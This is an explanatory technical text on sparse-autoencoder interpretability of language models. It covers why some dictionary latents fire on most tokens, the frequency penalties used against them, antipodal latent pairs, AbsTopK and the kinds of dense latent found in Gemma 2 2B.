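Researchers had already tried to penalize individual latents for how often they fire. The forum post *experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity* describes a "sparsity-frequency penalty". Nine latents in its dictionary still fired on more than 10% of tokens. Most seemed, on a quick look, to have reasonable interpretations, but some probably mixed several meanings.

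The method's largest use so far is in Gemma Scope 2, where McDougall and colleagues use two penalties. The main one, the quadratic L0 penalty, squares the distance from a target L0, not the frequency of each latent. Like the ordinary L0 penalty, it doesn't depend on which latents fire, so they add a second penalty specifically for high-frequency latents. Smith and colleagues had used a single penalty both to control L0 and to discourage high-frequency latents.

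According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every model in the release was trained with this additional penalty and a version of the Matryoshka loss. Smith and colleagues had listed Matryoshka training among the methods they hadn't yet combined with their penalty. The two probably have opposite effects on the first part of the dictionary, because Matryoshka training favors latents that are useful on many tokens, while the frequency penalty limits how often latents fire. In the Gemma 3 1B dictionaries, the early latents did fire considerably more often than later ones.

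The combination with the tanh penalty and other changes that Anthropic published on its Transformer Circuits Thread in January 2025 was also untested. A frequency penalty that also trained the encoder weights, as Anthropic's does, could lower the pre-activations of a latent that is on for almost every token, but only when those pre-activations fall within the estimator's window.

### Breaking up a real dense signal

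A more basic objection is that some signals in a language model may be present on most tokens. A commenter on the research notes asked whether dense latents might together describe a subspace, a set of directions that the model uses as a unit. If so, each latent could look meaningless by itself, and a penalty that split the group into latents that activate less often would make the dictionary match the model's representation less closely, even if interpretability scores improved.

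If a signal varies over a plane on every token, one training run might cover the plane with latents along its horizontal and vertical axes, while another might use the two diagonals. Both would reconstruct the signal equally well, so neither set of axes is necessarily meaningful. Someone studying one latent at a time would see only part of the signal.

The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that dense latents span much the same subspace when the random starting weights change, although the individual latents differ. Sun and colleagues also argue from experiments on Gemma 2 2B that dense latents reflect a dense subspace in the residual stream.

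The same reader asked why the spread of firing frequencies should matter at all. An ordinary sparsity penalty has a rationale in terms of description length, the amount of information needed to specify an activation, but the squared term has no comparable justification. In fact, description length can favor the uneven dictionary. If latents fire independently, the number of bits needed to record which ones are active on a token is

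$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[-p_i \log_2 p_i - (1-p_i)\log_2(1-p_i)\right]$$

This comes to about 1,180 bits for the even dictionary and 830 for the uneven one. A latent that fires half the time adds only one bit per token, while each firing of a rare latent adds about 12 bits because it must be identified among many others. Real latents don't fire independently, so these figures are only illustrative. But a preference for short descriptions is not a general reason to remove dense latents.

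A member of the DeepMind team replied that training methods without a principled basis often work well in machine learning, as long as the evaluation measures what researchers care about. The reader agreed, but doubted that automated interpretability scores meet that condition. The team also accepted that the penalty might target the wrong thing. It was moving away from work on sparse autoencoders and offered the method as an idea for others to build on, not as a replacement for the standard penalty. Smith and colleagues suggest that some dense latents may be faults of training and others legitimate. If so, a better loss would have to distinguish them by something other than how often they fire.

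## Whether dense latents are artifacts or real signals

Smith and colleagues could remove dense latents with their frequency penalty, but they could not tell which ones were training artifacts. Sun and colleagues object to such penalties because they believe many dense latents reflect signals that are present in the language model on a large share of tokens. Their experiments give good evidence that these signals exist in the activations, but more limited evidence that the model uses them, and only for some of the latents.

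### Retraining without the dense directions

If dense latents were merely a habit of the training method, autoencoders should produce them whatever the activations contain. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text. From every activation, they removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents' decoder directions. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace, the new activation is

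$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x$$

They then trained new autoencoders on x′, and few dense latents appeared in the remaining directions. When they instead removed a control subspace spanned by non-dense latents, the new autoencoders still learned dense latents. An earlier workshop version of this work, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that no new dense latents appeared after the dense subspace was removed.

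The dense subspace is probably a small part of the layer's activation space. The public Gemma Scope dictionary for this layer has about 105 dense latents, which can span at most about 105 of the 2,304 dimensions, or under 5%.

This is strong evidence against the idea that training produces dense latents from any data, but it has two weaknesses. Directions active on most tokens probably hold more variance than the control directions, so the two removals may differ in more than density. Layer 25, the model's last layer, is also atypical. The share of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23, then rises in the last two layers, where many of these latents relate to the model's output.

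Sun and colleagues also tracked the number of dense latents during these training runs and found that it stabilized within about 100,000 steps. They take this as a sign that dense latents are not noise from late in training. This stability also distinguishes them from the always-on latents that a large activation mean creates before training, since those should fade as the bias learns the mean. But an artifact could also appear early and persist, so the retraining result is stronger evidence that dense latents are real signals.

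A comparison between layers also suggests that dense latents are real signals. The researchers measured the angles between the subspaces spanned by different layers' dense latents, those that fire on more than 20% of tokens (0° means the same subspace, 90° means perpendicular). Layers 0 to 4 largely share one subspace and layers 10 to 22 share another, even though each layer's autoencoder was trained separately. For random sets of 100 non-dense latents, the angles were close to 90°. That control is weaker than it looks, because two random samples from dictionaries of 16,384 latents would rarely include the same concept even if both dictionaries contained it.

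### Latents in opposite pairs

Most dense latents have a partner that points the other way. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score, which multiplies the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions and takes the highest product over all possible partners:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

If the encoder directions have a similarity of −0.95 and the decoder directions −0.98, the score is 0.93. Two near-identical latents would also score close to 1, since both similarities would be close to 1. However, the researchers found that scores approached 1 only when both similarities were close to −1.

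The score rises with firing frequency, and the densest latents score near the maximum. This pattern appears in JumpReLU dictionaries for two layers of Gemma 2 2B and in TopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small, so neither activation function alone explains it. According to the workshop paper, the two latents in a pair never fire on the same token.

### Why one signed signal takes two latents

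Suppose the activation contains a signal s along a direction d, and s is positive on some tokens and negative on others. All five designs only allow activations of zero or more, so a latent with direction d can reproduce s = 2 but not s = −2. A latent with the opposite direction can supply the missing half:

$$f_+ = \max(0, s), \qquad f_- = \max(0, -s), \qquad f_+\,d + f_-\,(-d) = s\,d$$

At most one of the two latents fires on any token, so their firing frequencies add up to at most 100%. If s is positive about as often as it is negative, neither latent fires on more than about half of tokens.

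A single latent could also represent s by staying on all the time with a constant added, as in the dense solutions at large k. But a pair is usually more efficient because neither latent has to fire when s is close to zero. Suppose a JumpReLU autoencoder has λ = 0.5 and s follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best threshold is √0.5, or about 0.71, so each latent in the pair fires on 24% of tokens. The pair adds 0.24 to the loss in penalties and 0.08 in reconstruction error, a total of 0.32. The always-on latent reconstructs s perfectly but adds 0.5 in penalties. With TopK, a pair likewise allows another latent to be active whenever s is too weak to rank among the k largest.

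Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a version of this for an L1 penalty. The theory describes the best possible solution for a single signal. When λ is small, reconstruction is almost perfect, so the position of the bias matters mainly through the penalty. With the bias at b, the latents must supply the distance from b to the signal, and the average penalty is

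$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,|s - b|$$

Setting the bias to the signal's median minimizes this average. Half of the signal's values then lie above the bias and half below, so each member of the pair fires on at most half of tokens.

The exception is a signal that takes its lowest value on more than half of tokens. The median then equals that lowest value, so the signal never falls below the bias and one latent is enough. For example, a concept needs one latent if it is absent on 60% of tokens, but two if it is absent on 40%.

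The reason for the switch is clearer with a single latent. Raising the bias a little above the signal's lowest value lowers the activation needed on every token where the concept is present, but it adds an error wherever the concept is absent. If q is the share of tokens where it is absent, the best compromise leaves an error there of

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}$$

A latent pointing downwards can reduce the loss only if the error exceeds λ/2, as in the earlier shrinkage calculation, and this happens when q is below one half. With λ = 1, the error must exceed 0.5. It is 0.33 at q = 0.6, which is too small, and 0.75 at q = 0.4, which is large enough.

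The calculation may also explain why one latent in a pair can be hard to interpret. If a concept is present on 60% of tokens, the median falls among its weaker values. The downward latent then responds to the 40% of tokens where the concept is absent and the 10% where it is weakest. A person reading its top examples would see texts that have nothing in common except that the concept is missing.

Dorrell confirmed the result in a simulation where training used only two of the ten available latents. But the theory's limit of one half on how often a latent fires doesn't apply exactly to the dictionaries that Sun and colleagues studied, which used TopK and JumpReLU. Under an L0 penalty, the best bias is the one that keeps latents inactive most often. If a concept is absent on 40% of tokens and varies widely on the rest, the best solution sets the bias at the value for absence and uses one latent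 that fires on 60%. Some latents do fire on more than half of tokens, including those in the radiology model that fired on almost every token, so the limit is only a tendency outside Dorrell's assumptions.

### Allowing negative activations

If the ban on negative activations causes the pairs, lifting it should remove them. Sun and colleagues tried this with a variant of TopK that ranks latents by the absolute size of their pre-activations and keeps the sign:

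$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} \pi_i(x) & \text{if } |\pi_i(x)| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The antipodal pairs disappeared, as Dorrell also notes. The pairing therefore comes from the activation function.

Requiring activations to be nonnegative does not explain why pairs of opposite latents are dense. If one latent fires on 30% of tokens and its opposite on 25%, a signed latent that replaces both should fire on about 55%. Allowing negative activations would halve the number of latents used for such signals but make each one denser. The number of latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens would then fall even though the signals were unchanged.

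Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) studied this variant more fully in *AbsTopK*. They argue that many concepts naturally have two opposite sides, and that ordinary autoencoders either split them into separate latents or lose one side. In one example, a single latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. They trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK autoencoders on four language models, including GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity.

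Part of that advantage may come from comparing the designs at equal width. A signed dictionary of M latents can reproduce anything that 2M ordinary latents arranged in antipodal pairs can, so AbsTopK has up to twice as many usable directions. The comparison with JumpReLU is even weaker, because the researchers varied its sparsity by adjusting the threshold by hand. Their main results don't include firing frequencies or antipodality, so the evidence that antipodal pairs disappear comes from Sun and colleagues. Signed latents could also introduce a new ambiguity, since training might assign unrelated concepts to the two sides of one latent.

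### Six kinds of dense latent

To find out what dense latents represent, Sun and colleagues examined the Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B. They identified six classes, using an automated test for each:

| Class | What the latents follow | Measured example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | A layer 5 latent that is strongest at the start of sentences, with a rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
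| Context-binding | A subject that recurs in the current text | A layer 13 pair that steered continuations towards the intended subject in 81.5% of the counted changes |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the choice of next token | Over 20% of the encoder weight in just ten of 2,304 directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | 21 latents at layer 25, a fifth of all dense latents there |
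| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | A score of about 0.8 out of 1 for many early-layer latents, where 0.5 is chance |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | One antipodal pair, with a cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The position latents seem to follow the structure of a text rather than its punctuation. A latent that marks the start of paragraphs did not respond to extra line breaks the researchers had inserted for formatting. However, latents for sentences and paragraphs were hard to tell apart, and some may combine the two signals.

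The context-binding latents are the most unusual class because what they fire on changes from text to text. In one document, one latent of the layer 13 pair fired on children's mental health and the other on mentions of a podcast. In another document, the first fired on a restaurant chain's promotions and the second on financial measures. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model uses such directions to track whichever ideas are important in the current text.

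They tested this by steering. After at least 400 tokens of text, they removed the pair's subspace from the activation and added one latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text. A language model then judged which latent's earlier passages the continuation resembled more. Latents qualified for the class when more than 75% of the changes were as intended. The directions can therefore influence what the model writes, but steering at double strength doesn't show how the model uses them in normal operation.

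This class also raises a problem for automated interpretability scores. When the researchers gave a language model examples of one layer 12 latent from a single text, it gave specific explanations, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet. With examples from different texts, its explanations became vague, such as lists of related items. The usual scoring method draws examples from many texts, so it would probably give such a latent a low score even if the latent had a consistent function. This may explain some of the low scores that Smith and colleagues found for frequent latents.

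The nullspace latents are named for directions in the final activation that barely affect the output of the unembedding matrix, which turns that activation into a score for every possible next token. A signal in these directions can still affect the prediction, because the model rescales the whole activation before computing the scores. A larger signal there shrinks the rest of the rescaled activation, which makes the prediction less confident without favouring any particular token. Sun and colleagues link the nullspace latents to this kind of confidence regulation. Stolfo et al. (2025), in *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, had already found that dense latents reconstruct a part of the unembedding matrix that earlier work connected to the model's internal computation.

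Alphabet latents show that density can depend on the layer. Each one has its strongest effects on tokens that begin with the same letter or letters, such as "b" or "br". Of the 114 found in layer 25, the final layer before the model outputs a token, only 21 were dense. No alphabet latents were dense in earlier layers.

To test whether latents track meaningful words, the researchers used about 200,000 tokens from a corpus with grammatical labels. A score of 0.8 could mean that 80% of the tokens on which a latent fires are meaningful words, and 80% of those on which it doesn't fire are not. Narrower categories, such as verbs, were worse predictors of when the latents fired. The match is good but far from exact, so these latents may respond to something that only overlaps with the grammatical category.

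The principal-component class is the least informative about meaning. Sun and colleagues found only one pair of dense latents that consistently reproduced the few directions with the most variance, as the dense solutions at large k would. This pair had no obvious interpretation. Most other dense latents had little of their length in the top five directions.

Together, the six classes explain less than half of the dense latents. The researchers chose the cut-offs themselves, and a few latents passed more than one test. The classification used one width and one level of sparsity per layer, so the proportions may differ in other dictionaries.

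### The ten densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder

Brian Chen and Joshua Batson provided independent support in an April 2025 note on the densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder, which had 30 million latents and was trained by Anthropic on one of its Claude models. They found interpretations that seemed plausible to them for six of the ten densest latents. Many related to basic features of text, including content words, line breaks and commas. Chen and Batson write that they had often assumed dense latents were noise or background activity.

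The sample is very small, and the interpretations are the authors' best attempts. They did not test how well the interpretations predict when the latents fire. Still, they found plausible meanings for these six dense latents in a different kind of dictionary and a different language model.

Chen and Batson were surprised that these latents existed, because larger dictionaries tend to split broad latents into narrower ones and 30 million latents leave plenty of room for splitting. Since the dense latents persisted, Chen and Batson suspected that all ten have an interpretable role. Dorrell's theory may explain why dense latents persist in ordinary autoencoders. A signal that varies along a single line never needs more than two latents, however wide the dictionary. But when a signal varies in many directions within a plane, the best solution under an L1 penalty can use a separate latent for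 each direction if the dictionary has room.

The transcoder's dense latents did not form antipodal pairs. Two that seemed to have opposite meanings, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it might, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. The latents for content words, line breaks and commas were fairly similar to one another, with cosine similarities of about 0.5.

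This is consistent with the results for autoencoders. An autoencoder reproduces its own input, so the two sides of a signed signal must have opposite decoder directions. A transcoder instead predicts the feed-forward layers' output from that input, and as Chen and Batson point out, there is no reason to expect opposite signals in the residual stream to lead to opposite transformations.

### Dense latents as mixtures of sparse ones

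Sun and colleagues don't claim that every dense latent is a real signal. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts, and regard telling the two apart as an unsolved problem. A latent of this kind would fire whenever any one of several concepts is present. If m concepts each occur independently on a fraction p of tokens, its frequency is

$$1 - (1 - p)^m$$

If p is 0.076%, the mean frequency in the earlier example, a latent would have to combine 139 concepts to fire on 10% of tokens and about 910 to fire on half. If each concept occurs on 1% of tokens, 11 and 69 concepts would be enough. Mixtures could therefore easily produce dense latents if the concepts are fairly common, but would have to be very large if the concepts are rare.

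A latent has only one decoder direction, so such a mixture helps reconstruction only if the concepts' directions have something in common. Suppose many concepts each have a small component along d. The activation would then have a component along d on most tokens, even if the language model never used d as a variable of its own. Removing d before retraining would remove the dense latent in this case too. The retraining experiment therefore shows that the density is in the activations, but it can't distinguish a single dense variable that the model uses from an overlap among many sparse concepts.

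Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work on wrongly set L0 partly supports the view that dense latents are mixtures of concepts. In their artificial data, BatchTopK latents matched the known concepts when L0 equalled the true average number of concepts per input. Latents mixed concepts that tend to occur together when L0 was too low, and mixed concepts in other ways when it was too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0.

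A small calculation shows why a low L0 leads to mixing. Suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions a and b, both with strength 1, and B is present on 40% of the tokens where A is. If the autoencoder has room for only one latent on these tokens, it can use the direction a + tb. The average squared error is

$$0.4\,(1-t)^2 + 0.6\,t^2$$

The error is lowest at t = 0.4, where it is 0.24, compared with 0.40 for a latent that represents A alone. Training therefore adds some of B to the latent for A.

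But this kind of mixing doesn't make a latent dense. In the example, the latent still fires only when A is present, although its decoder direction has changed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that mixtures occur, but they did not measure whether mixed latents fire more often.

The measured trend is also evidence against a low L0 being the main cause of dense latents. If it were, they should become rarer as L0 rises towards the right value. On Gemma 2 9B, they were almost absent from the sparsest dictionaries and more common at higher L0. Mixing caused by too high an L0 would fit this trend, but so would real signals that are too weak to activate a latent when L0 is low. Sun and colleagues found that at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, changing L0 or the width neither removed the latents aligned with the main direction of variance nor added many more. Those latents, at least, don't seem to depend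 on a badly chosen L0.

### What comes from the data and what from the autoencoder

The data determine which directions carry a signal on most tokens. The retraining experiment and the similar subspaces in neighbouring layers both support this. Because latent activations cannot be negative, a signed signal appears as two latents instead of one, and each fires on only some of the tokens that carry the signal.

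The number of those latents that count as dense also depends on the sparsity penalty. In the JumpReLU example above, each member of the pair fires on 24% of tokens when λ is 0.5. Raising λ to 1.7 moves the threshold to 1.3, and each then fires on just under 10%. The signal in the activations hasn't changed, but the dictionary no longer has a dense latent for it. So if no latent fires on more than 10% of tokens, that is weak evidence that the dictionary has found a sparser description of the model.

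A constant or slowly varying part of the activation may explain some dense latents. In both the workshop paper and the later one, some of these latents have decoder directions close to that of the decoder bias, which represents a typical activation. This may be because the typical component is larger on some tokens than on others, so a latent or a pair of latents has to supply the variation.

Latents can also fire often because an autoencoder is applied to data unlike its training data. Dorrell trained a ReLU autoencoder on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and applied it to the same text at other layers. One latent that fired on 1% to 3% of tokens at layer 8 fired on 84% to 99% at layer 10. Reconstruction at layer 10 had failed completely, so the high frequency came from the mismatch and not from a signal the latent had learned. Changing the text can have a similar effect. For example, a latent for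 French loan words in English fires widely on French Wikipedia. Sun and colleagues used each Gemma Scope autoencoder on the layer it was trained on, so a mismatch between layers can't explain their results.

If some signals really are dense, an autoencoder could represent them outside the sparse dictionary. Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, hypothesize that activations contain a dense component with few dimensions, which the model needs but which a sparse code suits badly. They add a small linear path alongside BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders:

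$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + U V x$$

Here V reduces the activation to r numbers, with r much smaller than n, and U turns them back into a vector of length n. This path can be active on every token and can take either sign, so it can represent a signed dense signal without using a pair of latents or any of the L0 budget.
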